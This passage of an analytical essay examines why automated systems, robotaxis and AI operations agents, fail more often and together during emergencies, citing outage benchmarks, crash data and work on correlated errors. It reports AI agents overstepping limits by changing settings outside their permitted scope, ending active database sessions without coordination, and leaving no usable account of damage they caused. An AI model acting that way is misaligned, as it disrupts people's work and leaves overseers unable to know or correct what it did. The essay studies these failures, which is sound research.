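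In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 such problems on running cloud applications, with faults ranging from wrong settings to failing disks. The agents had to name the cause and then fix it. Among the best agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model did both correctly in 60.7 per cent of runs, and Stratus, using the same model, fixed 78.5 per cent of the problems. The researchers credit Stratus's success to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. Agents also fixed between 22 and 62 per cent of the problems they had diagnosed wrongly, sometimes by noticing that the fault persisted and trying something else. That is encouraging in a test, but on a live system every wrong attempt is another change that engineers have to take into account.

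Real outages are messier than most tests, so the researchers also added short, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. Every agent became worse at diagnosis. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 54.8 to 39.6 per cent on the combined measure. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and several times they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit. In an outage that people are handling, many of the anomalies will come from the responders' own changes.

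The agents also did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests had not included. Claude Code solved 28.2 per cent of these, compared with 60.8 per cent of problems borrowed from older tests. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise figure, and Claude Code did better on them with the disturbances than without. But some of the problems involved a kind of failure that matters in large outages, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone, as Amazon's lease managers did. No agent identified both interacting causes in any of these problems.

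Newer models still often fail to repair outages. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,000 trials of ten recent models on 20 tasks, with an hour for each. To pass, an agent had to restore normal service under continuing traffic, with a lasting fix and without changing anything outside the permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64.3 per cent of the time. Averaged over different amounts of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, while the ten models together passed 35 per cent. The agents were fast, though, and half of those that took a correct step took their first within 3.3 minutes.

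Agents often failed because of what they did next. In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent had changed a setting it was not allowed to touch, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. Those 448 cases were about 15 per cent of all trials. In another 672 failures, the agent had carried out every step of the correct solution. About half of those agents stopped before the service had recovered. Most of the others spoiled the repair with a further change, for example by raising a limit past its safe maximum after setting it correctly. Agents that made no more changes after a complete fix passed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those that kept making changes. Some of that gap may arise because agents keep working when they can see that something is still wrong.

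Outages also tend to involve several faults at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected around 60 faults in an hour, with about six active at any moment, and gave the agent a turn every two minutes. Agents often worked out which alarms belonged together, but none of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults in time. The researchers deliberately made the test harsh by removing each fault after only four to twelve minutes, and neither of the two models they used was among the strongest available.

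The test's most useful measurement is the harm to users, meaning failed or slow requests, compared with a run in which nobody did anything. The best combination of agent and model reduced that harm to 77 per cent of the do-nothing level, and the worst raised it to 150 per cent. Twelve of the 18 combinations left users better off than inaction, and six left them worse off. Differences of a few points may be chance, but the same agent could help with one model and do harm with the other. OpenAI's coding agent Codex cut the harm to 86 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna and increased it to 132 per cent with Kimi K2.5. Conventional automation, a set of fixed rules without any AI, raised it to 111 per cent, which was worse than most of the AI combinations. Agents never attempted the operations that the test forbade outright, such as deleting the whole environment, but up to 35 per cent of one agent's actions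 fell outside the area affected by the fault.

People repair faults safely far more often than automated systems do, at least in databases. Fu and colleagues cite a test called DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults and the best automated system 17.9 per cent. They also cite *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which gave agents vague instructions for operating software, such as ones that did not make clear which object to change. The agents overstepped the intended limits in 56 to 68 per cent of runs. Instructions during an outage are often hurried, so they are probably often vague in this way.

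Responders also need to know what an agent has done. Kaya and colleagues tested small AI models on nine kinds of database in 9,468 trials. Agents that caused damage left no usable account of it at least 20 per cent of the time, mostly because they ran out of turns before they could report. Larger models may well do better. After such a failure, an engineer has to work out both the original fault and what further damage the agent did.

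In SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon, the agent works alone, so none of these results measures how often an agent disrupts a repair by people. *DiagDBench* (2026) comes a little closer with an example in which GPT-6 Astra tries to speed up a film database where a long-running operation is blocking others. The agent inspects the locks, ends sessions and removes the connections that replace them, with modest gains. Human database administrators who reviewed the attempt objected that ending active sessions could disrupt work in progress, and that the agent should have coordinated with the people doing that work.

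## Are failures really more common in emergencies, and why would they be?

The public knows about the blocked ambulances in Austin and the jammed hotline in San Francisco because responders complained and officials investigated. Incidents that come to light this way can't show whether automated systems fail more often in emergencies, or fail at about the same rate everywhere and are noticed more in emergencies. The evidence suggests that they do fail more often in emergencies, probably much more often, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

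### Why a safety average can hide the problem

A system can fail at a much higher rate at managed scenes than elsewhere, even if few of its failures happen there. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has five million encounters in a year, counting every junction, cyclist or parked lorry that calls for a decision. One in 5,000 of these, or 1,000, is a managed scene. The cars fail at one managed scene in 50, or 20 times. In the other 4,999,000 encounters they fail once in 10,000, or about 500 times. The failure rate is 200 times higher at managed scenes, but only 20 of the 520 failures, about 4 per cent, happen there.

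The fleet's overall rate is 1.04 failures per 10,000 encounters. If a software update cut the 500 everyday failures to 450 but made the cars twice as likely to fail at managed scenes, the overall rate would drop to 0.98. The company would see an improvement even though fire crews were having twice as much trouble with its cars.

If managed scenes are a fraction *p* of encounters and the system fails *r* times as often there as elsewhere, their share of all failures is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). When *p* is one in 5,000, that share reaches half only if *r* is about 5,000. For a system that fails in one of every 10,000 encounters elsewhere, this would mean failing at half of all managed scenes. Managed scenes can account for half the harm at a much lower *r* if each failure there does more harm. For example, 20 failures at managed scenes do as much harm as 500 elsewhere if each does 25 times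 as much harm.

A list that responders compile can instead exaggerate the share of failures that happen in emergencies. Nearly every incident in a fire department's log happened at an emergency or outside a fire station, because that is where firefighters are. The log would look the same even if the cars performed worse everywhere else.

### The missing count of scenes passed safely

Calculating the failure rate requires a count of the scenes that went well. Waymo has released one figure that comes close. Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* attributes the number in its title to a company spokesperson and says it covers only California. But the figure includes any encounter with an active emergency vehicle, and many of these vehicles were presumably just driving past with their sirens on.

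Suppose five of those 50,000 encounters go badly each week. That is one in 10,000, no worse than the everyday rate in the invented example. But if only 500 of the encounters are managed scenes, and all five failures happen there, the failure rate at those scenes is one in 100. Waymo's figure is compatible with either rate. NHTSA's (2026) letter to developers doesn't help, because it describes a pattern of interference but doesn't count the incidents or the scenes.

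Data from the San Francisco blackout partly avoid the problem. The city had 42 incident reports that day, compared with six for the same hours on the previous Saturday. Waymo had suspended its service for much of the evening, so the rate per mile probably rose more than sevenfold. However, people may have been more willing to report a stalled car during a blackout. The comparison also covers the whole city on both days, so it doesn't show whether failures are more common at managed scenes than on other streets.

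Tesla's crashes provide a rougher check. The sixteen at responders' scenes would make up about one in thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot review. Drivers come up behind slow or stopped traffic far more often than they find a fire engine parked in their lane, so if the risk per encounter were equal, the share should be much smaller. But NHTSA was looking for crashes into emergency vehicles, which inflates the share. Drivers without automation may also be more likely to hit a fire engine than other traffic each time they encounter one, in which case these scenes are more dangerous for all drivers, not just those using Autopilot.

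There is no equivalent count for AI agents. A company could compile one from its own records by checking, for every outage, which agents had access to the affected systems and whether they hindered the response.

### Why crash reports leave out blocked ambulances

American regulators collect data on automated vehicles, but mostly on crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which sets out what companies must report, defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An impact counts even if the automated vehicle only contributed to it. But a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for three minutes hasn't had a crash under this definition unless the ambulance hits something while trying to get past.

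Under NHTSA's order, a driverless car that backs over a fire hose and damages it has had a reportable crash, even if no other vehicle is involved and the hose is worth less than $1,000. But if the same car held up four ambulances without crashing, its operator wouldn't have to report it. NHTSA says in the order that it will consider incidents other than crashes when it looks for defects, but it doesn't require companies to report them.

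Some crashes at managed scenes will be missing too. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that a manufacturer has to report a crash only once it has received notice of it. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators contacted the company a month later. Companies may also ask to keep the written description of a crash confidential, and that description is often the only place a researcher could learn that the car had hit, for example, a police car at a closed-off lane.

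Manufacturers and state officials both think the data are inadequate, but they want opposite remedies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that the reports can't support statistical comparisons because they don't include the number of vehicles in use or miles driven. It wants to end the reporting duty for driver-assistance systems, which would remove one of the few sources on crashes like Tesla's. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argue for continuing the reports and warn that narrower rules hide patterns of minor failures that could be early signs of a defect. The carmakers are right about the missing mileage, but the remedy is to collect it along with the reports.

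### Publicity and a growing fleet

Crash reports understate failures at managed scenes, but publicity probably exaggerates their share, because a robotaxi that drives up to an arrest is more likely to make the news than one that blocks an empty side street. Scripps News describes a widely shared video in which a Waymo passes within feet of a man whom police have ordered to the ground. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, notes that driverless taxis had been making headlines for impeding responders. Such coverage also encourages people to report incidents they would once have ignored. There is no reason to think that these opposing biases cancel out.

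The growth of the fleet matters more than either in judging whether things are getting worse. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 271.3 million by June 2026. It therefore drove more miles in those nine months than in all the years before, and responders should have had more trouble with the cars in that period even if the cars had neither improved nor deteriorated.

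The effect is stronger over longer periods. KALW (2023) reported that San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained in August 2023 of five incidents in a single week. Some cars in such incidents had driven through emergency tape, and police had smashed the windows of others to disable them. Waymo's researchers had only 7.1 million driverless miles to analyse for a paper published the following year. The company has more recently driven over 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in under two weeks. Five incidents a week would therefore be a far lower rate per mile than in 2023, although some of the cars then belonged to Cruise and Waymo's miles now come from many more cities.

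Growth can also raise the failure rate itself for a while, because in each new city the cars are driving on unfamiliar streets and the fire crews aren't used to dealing with them. In July 2026, Axios counted 11 American cities with driverless Waymos and four more to come.

A fire chief, however, has to plan for the number of blocked engines, no matter how many miles the robotaxis drive. Live in the Future's article cites projections by the bank Goldman Sachs, and its headline figure is a fleet of 62,800 robotaxis, about 16 times as many as Waymo recalled in June 2026. If the failure rate stayed constant, five bad encounters a week would become about 80.

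### How do human drivers compare?

Waymo's latest safety data cover five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance there, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury. The first figure amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large for chance to explain. However, the human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) mentions another limit raised by analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

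But these figures leave out even more cases of obstruction than the federal reports do. To match the way police record human crashes, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If an ambulance swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a lamp post, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it won't appear in the comparison.

Robotaxis can make a city safer overall and still be worse than human drivers at a fire. To cancel out the safety benefit, delays from obstruction would have to have seriously harmed about 55 people over the same 271 million miles, and the known incidents account for far fewer. Cities rarely investigate how a delay affected a patient, so the true harm could be larger than the record shows, though probably not by enough to outweigh the benefit.

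There is so little information about human drivers that it is hard to establish whether driverless cars are worse at a fire. The Emergency Responder Safety Institute, an American group, has counted several dozen responders a year killed at the roadside by passing vehicles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 50 deaths a year would be one for every 64 billion miles. Over the distance that Waymo has covered, average human drivers would have had well under a one per cent chance of killing a responder. Even a fleet that killed responders at ten times the human rate would probably not have killed one yet, so an absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of how driverless cars compare with human drivers.

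Obstruction is more common than death and would make a better comparison, but there don't seem to be national figures on how often human drivers get in responders' way. Counting fines wouldn't help much, since an officer on her way to a shooting has no time to write a ticket, and a driver who hesitates for 20 seconds and then moves leaves no record. For a fairer test, a city could use footage from cameras on fire engines. It could take a few hundred journeys, count the robotaxis and ordinary cars that each engine came up behind, and measure how long each vehicle took to clear the way.

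### The Berkeley survey

Responders could supply some of the missing information themselves. On 24 November 2026, *Survey asks EMS, fire and police* (2026), in the ambulance trade publication EMS1, announced a survey by the University of California, Berkeley. The article said the results could help shape vehicle design, policy and coordination with emergency services. According to Cedar News' *What's it like to respond around autonomous vehicles?* (2026), the survey is anonymous, takes five to eight minutes and is open to police, fire, ambulance and traffic management staff, particularly in cities where companies such as Waymo and Zoox operate. No results appear to have been published as of early December.

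The organisers also invite responders who have never encountered a driverless vehicle on a call. This is sensible, because surveying only people with an incident to report would repeat the bias of the incident reports. Volunteers may still be unusually annoyed or unusually interested. The survey will be more useful for estimating failure rates if responders are asked how many driverless vehicles they have encountered, including those that behaved well. An earlier national survey, *Do first responders trust connected and automated vehicles (CAVs)?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), measured trust, which can be high or low for reasons largely unrelated to how often the cars fail.

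### Four reasons why emergencies might be harder

The conditions that bring responders to a scene may also confuse the software. Heavy smoke, for example, brings a fire crew and also blocks a car's view of the street. If this is the main cause, responders tend to be present in the hard cases but don't make them harder, and the underlying problem is distribution shift, meaning that conditions differ from those the software was trained on. The Zoox car that drove into a smoke-covered fire scene fits this explanation, since there were no cones for it to misread. For AI agents, the best evidence comes from the tests by Clark and colleagues, in which harmless disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis even though no responders were involved. If the explanation is right, a car should do as badly at a burning building just before the first fire engine arrives as just after.

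Responders may also make the scene harder for an AI to handle, because they replace written rules with gestures, parked vehicles and improvised instructions. For example, a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

Accounts differ on how well Waymo's cars follow hand signals. Waymo (2024) listed "real-time response to first responder hand signals and directions" among the features it had developed with the help of emergency officials. It also reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing company, had found its responder programme consistent with industry standards, though a programme can meet those standards without the cars obeying every officer. AI Directory reports that an Austin police leader said the cars often did not respond to hand signals, despite what Waymo had told responders. Both accounts could be right if the cars recognise clear, standard signals but miss many that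 a hurried officer makes at night.

An officer directing traffic after a football match would be a good test, because her gestures override the usual rules when there is no emergency. If robotaxis fail as often there as at crash scenes, the gestures are the problem. If they cope well, the cause must be something else about the emergency.

Another possible cause is that AI systems fall back on people who are busy during an emergency. More cars need help, but the emergency also occupies the people who would normally give it, both the police on the street and, as the San Francisco blackout showed, the remote staff. Even if the cars hesitated no more often than usual, each hesitation would last longer and so block the road. Similarly, a software agent might ask an on-call engineer for permission during an outage, when she has the least time to read the request.

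Companies could check this by recording when each car asked for help and when it received a usable answer. Help can be slow even when only one car needs it, as in Dallas, where nothing suggests that Waymo's staff were overloaded.

The remaining explanation is selection. People get called only to the cases that automation couldn't handle. Suppose a company's software repairs 95 of every 100 faults and alerts an engineer to the other five. Every fault she sees is one the software failed to repair. If the company improves the software until it repairs 99, total failures fall by four-fifths, but the one fault that still reaches her is probably the hardest, so the software may look worse to her than before.

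Selection probably accounts for much of what engineers see, including some of the 75 per cent of incidents in which Nash found that people had to intervene. Selection explains much less of what happens on the roads, because a gas explosion brings out the fire brigade whether or not a robotaxi is nearby. It also can't explain failures that begin after people have arrived. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, engineers had been at work for hours when automatic failover began removing healthy capacity. Selection is therefore enough of an explanation if the automation usually fails first and people come because of it, but if the failures start once people are there, something about the emergency or the response must be contributing.

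On roads, the evidence is strongest that unusual conditions and improvised instructions make cars hesitate, and that slow help turns a hesitation into a blockage. The effects of these causes can also multiply. Suppose that smoke and confusion make a car four times as likely to get stuck, gestures make it another five times as likely, and slow help makes a stuck car ten times as likely to stay long enough to matter. If the effects are independent, the failure rate is 200 times higher, as in the invented example, even though no single cause raises it more than tenfold. Removing any one cause would help a lot, and faster help alone would bring the factor down from 200 to 20.

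### Bainbridge's ironies

Researchers noticed a similar problem in factories and cockpits long before there were robotaxis. Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The remaining work is usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

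Monitoring an automated system and taking over when something goes wrong are both harder than they sound. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and Bainbridge cited research showing that attention slips within about half an hour. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand also loses practice, and may not know what state it is in when she has to take over. But she takes over only when something has gone wrong, and as Nash summarises the point, fixing it is likely to need more knowledge than normal operation does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

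Her argument makes selection more worrying because the automation that leaves people with the hardest cases also takes away the practice they got from the easy ones.

The evidence since then mostly supports her, with some important exceptions. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it was working, but people did worse when it failed. The drop was most serious when the automation chose actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. If this carries over to AI agents, an agent that suggests causes during an outage should leave engineers better prepared for its failure than one that chooses the repair.

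Some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. On-call engineers might similarly remember the commands but lose their sense of how the system fits together.

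The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Many of the earlier experiments used students and simplified tasks, so experienced staff with good training may avoid the problem. An on-call engineer probably falls between the students and the operators, because she knows her systems well but few companies train their engineers as thoroughly as a nuclear plant trains its operators.

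Bainbridge's argument is about what happens when people have to take over from automation. A system that rarely needs them can still prevent more harm than its failures cause, as Waymo's crash figures suggest.

### Wiener's clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, who studied how people work with machines in aircraft, used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce people's workload when it is already low and add to it when it is high. His main example was the flight computer. Programming it is easy while the aircraft is cruising and the crew have time to spare. But if air traffic control assigns a different runway shortly before landing, the pilots may have to type in a new route just when they most need to look out of the window.

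Wiener's evidence was mixed. His *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (1989) followed crews at two American airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, which was highly automated for its time. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but disagreed about whether automation had reduced their workload or errors. Their opinions also don't measure how much work they did in the busiest minutes.

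The San Francisco blackout fits this pattern better than the cockpit examples do. On a quiet day, a robotaxi makes almost no work for the emergency services. During the blackout, dispatchers had to wait on hold with Waymo just when far more emergency calls than usual were coming in. Wiener's pilots had extra work in busy periods, but they also got the benefit of automation in quiet ones. With robotaxis, the passengers and the company benefit, while much of the extra work in an emergency falls on dispatchers and fire crews who never chose to use the system. In 2023, Nicholson complained that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles", KALW reported.

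Automation can create work even when it doesn't block anything. Nash cites Dekker and Woods (2002), who argued that handing a task to a machine gives people new tasks, such as finding out what the machine is doing. During an outage, an engineer may have to work out whether a server disappeared because it broke or because a colleague or an agent switched it off.

But automation isn't always clumsy in a crisis. Most of the combinations of agent and model that Tian and colleagues tested left users better off than inaction, and the agents tested by Fu and colleagues often took a correct step before many on-call engineers could have opened a laptop. But these results don't include any time engineers might have spent checking or correcting the agents. Testing Wiener's idea would require measuring that time. A company could record how many minutes of work an agent saves its engineers and how many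 it takes up, both on ordinary days and during serious outages. An agent that saves an hour a day in a quiet month could still not be worth using if it takes up twenty minutes of an engineer's time while the payment service is down.

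## Why do many systems fail in the same emergency?

If automated systems fail more often in emergencies, they will also tend to fail together, even if different companies built them and nothing connects them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why. It analyzes N-version programming, a way of making critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority outvotes any version that gives a different answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, but the paper shows that they almost never will.

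### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Different teams might write many different programs for the same task. For any situation x, θ(x) is the share of those possible programs that would fail in it. Eckhardt and Lee called this share the intensity of coincident errors, but later researchers call it difficulty. A difficulty of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen program has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

Now pick two programs at random and put both in the same situation. The teams worked separately, so the chance that both programs fail in that situation is θ(x) times θ(x). Averaged over all the situations that might come up, the chance that both fail is

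E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average, and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between situations. (E[θ])² is the average failure rate multiplied by itself, which equals the probability that both programs fail only if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

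Suppose that 2 per cent of the situations driving systems encounter are emergencies. A randomly chosen system fails in 30.4 per cent of emergencies and 0.4 per cent of other situations, so its average failure rate is 1 per cent. If two such systems failed independently, both would fail in 0.01 per cent of situations. In the model, both fail in 0.02 × 0.304² + 0.98 × 0.004², or about 0.186 per cent, of situations, which is roughly 19 times as often. Emergencies account for 61 per cent of each system's failures but 99 per cent of the joint failures.

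One system's failure is evidence that the situation is an emergency, so once the first system has failed, the chance that the second fails too rises from 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent. With three systems, all three fail together more than 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Systems that rarely fail can still fail together if some situations are much harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, each program fails an average of twice in 10,000 tries. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion tries, but because difficulty varies, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. In situations so hard that most programs fail, adding more makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

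The model is simpler than a real emergency. It puts both systems in exactly the same situation, whereas two robotaxis at a fire see it from different angles. It also assumes that one system's failure doesn't make things harder for the other, which is often untrue on a narrow street.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference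 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 such inputs, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 180 degrees or zero, and these students forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions were to blame, because they had corrected the instructions after problems in an earlier experiment. The shared failures didn't come from students having had the same teachers either, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities.

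Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming too casual, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

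Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested the hypothesis that programs fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested it with 20 programs, using methods close to UCLA's, and had also rejected it.

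Knight and Leveson clearly have the better case on independence. It is less clear whether stricter development would reduce the overlap because, as they acknowledged, nobody had run a controlled comparison. Years later, one of the critics and two colleagues (Cai, Lyu and Vouk) still described fault correlation as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

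The experiment also had a more encouraging result, which people cite less often. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Agents from several companies made the most common mistake, which was to calculate the circle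 through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounts for much of that gain. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting works well when one program has an unusual fault, but it can't help when two of the three have the same fault.

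### Can different methods help?

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the teams find the same situations difficult. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let each development method have its own difficulty function, so that situations which are hard for programs built with method A may be easy for those built with method B. The chance that one program of each kind fails is then

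E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same situations and negative if they tend to fail in different ones. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than independence predicts, which the variance cannot do.

In the driving example, suppose half the emergencies involve heavy smoke and the other half involve hand signals. System A fails in 60.4 per cent of the smoky scenes and 0.4 per cent of all other situations. System B has the same failure rates, but for hand signals instead of smoke. Each still fails in 30.4 per cent of emergencies and 1 per cent of all situations, but they now fail together in only 0.0064 per cent of situations, compared with 0.186 per cent before.

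Having different weaknesses is very useful if one system can take over from the other, but it helps less if either system can obstruct responders. If one car of each kind is present at an emergency, the chance that both get stuck falls from 9 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but the chance that at least one gets stuck rises from 52 to 61 per cent. A fire crew on a narrow street might prefer the cars to have the same weakness, because a single stuck car is enough to block the road, while a city worried about cars stopping at every junction at once would prefer them to have different ones.

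Real emergencies can also present several problems at once. For example, a smoky fire scene often has a firefighter waving traffic through. Littlewood and colleagues point out that negative covariance would be very hard to establish for a real system. They also warn that if the second method is much less reliable than the first, combining them can do worse than using the better method twice. Different methods are still worth trying, but a company has to measure the benefit rather than assume it.

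### Four sources of correlation

Separately built systems fail together because the same emergencies are difficult for all of them. Real systems usually have more in common. They may run identical software, learn from the same training data or depend on the same service. One system's failure may also create the next one's emergency. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The simplest reason is that the systems run identical software. If every car in a fleet runs the same program, every car has the same faults, and so does any backup copy of the program. A backup can still help if its circumstances differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose machines ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82 per cent of the software failures, because many faults appear only when a computer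 is in a particular state. This may partly explain why most of Waymo's cars crossed the dark junctions in San Francisco while others, apparently running the same software, stopped and waited.

Shared training data can give different products the same weakness. Two companies may write their own driving software but train it on similar images, few of which show emergency lights at night. Buying from both companies would then provide less protection than it seems to. Researchers have looked for this kind of overlap mainly in language models, which most AI agents are built on.

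### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

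Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing older models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, two models will tend to choose it even if they learned from entirely different text, just as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes in geometry. Kim and colleagues compared companies, model designs and accuracy, but not training data, so their results can't show how much of the overlap the data caused.

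Shared errors matter most when one AI system checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether simple claims were true and counted how often both accepted the same false one. They tested 15 models, partly by reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. With one such method, errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet mixed pairs accepted false claims almost as often as same-family pairs (8.9 per cent of them, against 9.8 per cent), and with a second method the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

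Joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, and accuracy made a much larger difference. Both models accepted 0.5 per cent of false claims in the best pair and 29 per cent in the worst. A company that wants one agent to review another's commands should therefore give the reviewer's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different supplier.

A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote. The models' confidence may not reveal these shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from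 OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though this result is tentative because the study used only 46 questions.

None of these studies put agents in a real outage, and choosing an answer in a test is very different from deciding whether to restart a server. Still, if an engineer has switched off a server on purpose, two agents may well both see a fault and approve the same restart, and so might a third. Checking the incident record would help more than adding a third agent, because the record contains a fact that none of the models could have learned in training. Dung and Mai (2025) argue similarly that, in AI safety generally, several layers of protection help only to the extent that they don't all fail under the same conditions.

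### Shared services and chain reactions

Systems that run different software can still fail together if they rely on the same service. If two robotaxi companies use the same mobile network, both fleets may stop when it fails. Remote staff can also be a shared service, as they were for Waymo's cars in San Francisco, and so can a database, such as the one that failed at Amazon. The remedy is a second service that doesn't depend on the first, or a fallback that works without either.

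In a chain reaction, the systems need not have anything in common at the start. Suppose three servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 60. If failover software wrongly removes one, the other two receive 90 each and cope. If each had been receiving 70, the remaining two would receive 105 each and be overloaded. The same mistake causes an outage only when the system is already busy. In October 2025, Amazon's failover removed healthy capacity when customers had little to spare.

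Cars can also start chain reactions. A stalled robotaxi forces the car behind it to cross a solid line or stop, and that car may be the next to need help. Eckhardt and Lee's formula leaves this out, so it will understate joint failures wherever one failure makes the situation harder for everyone else.

### Hidden failures in power grids

Electrical engineers have studied this combination of dormant faults and chain reactions for decades. Power grids rely on protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault such as a short circuit. A relay can be defective without anyone noticing, because on most days there is no fault for it to detect. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (2000) gives the original definition of a hidden failure as one that remains undetected until another event in the system uncovers it.

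Suppose someone has set a relay on power line B so that it disconnects the line whenever the current is very high, even if there is no short circuit. For years the current never gets that high. Then lightning strikes line A, whose relay correctly disconnects it, and the power that line A was carrying shifts to line B. The relay on line B now disconnects a healthy line. The power shifts again, onto lines that are already heavily loaded, and more relays disconnect their lines, some correctly and some not.

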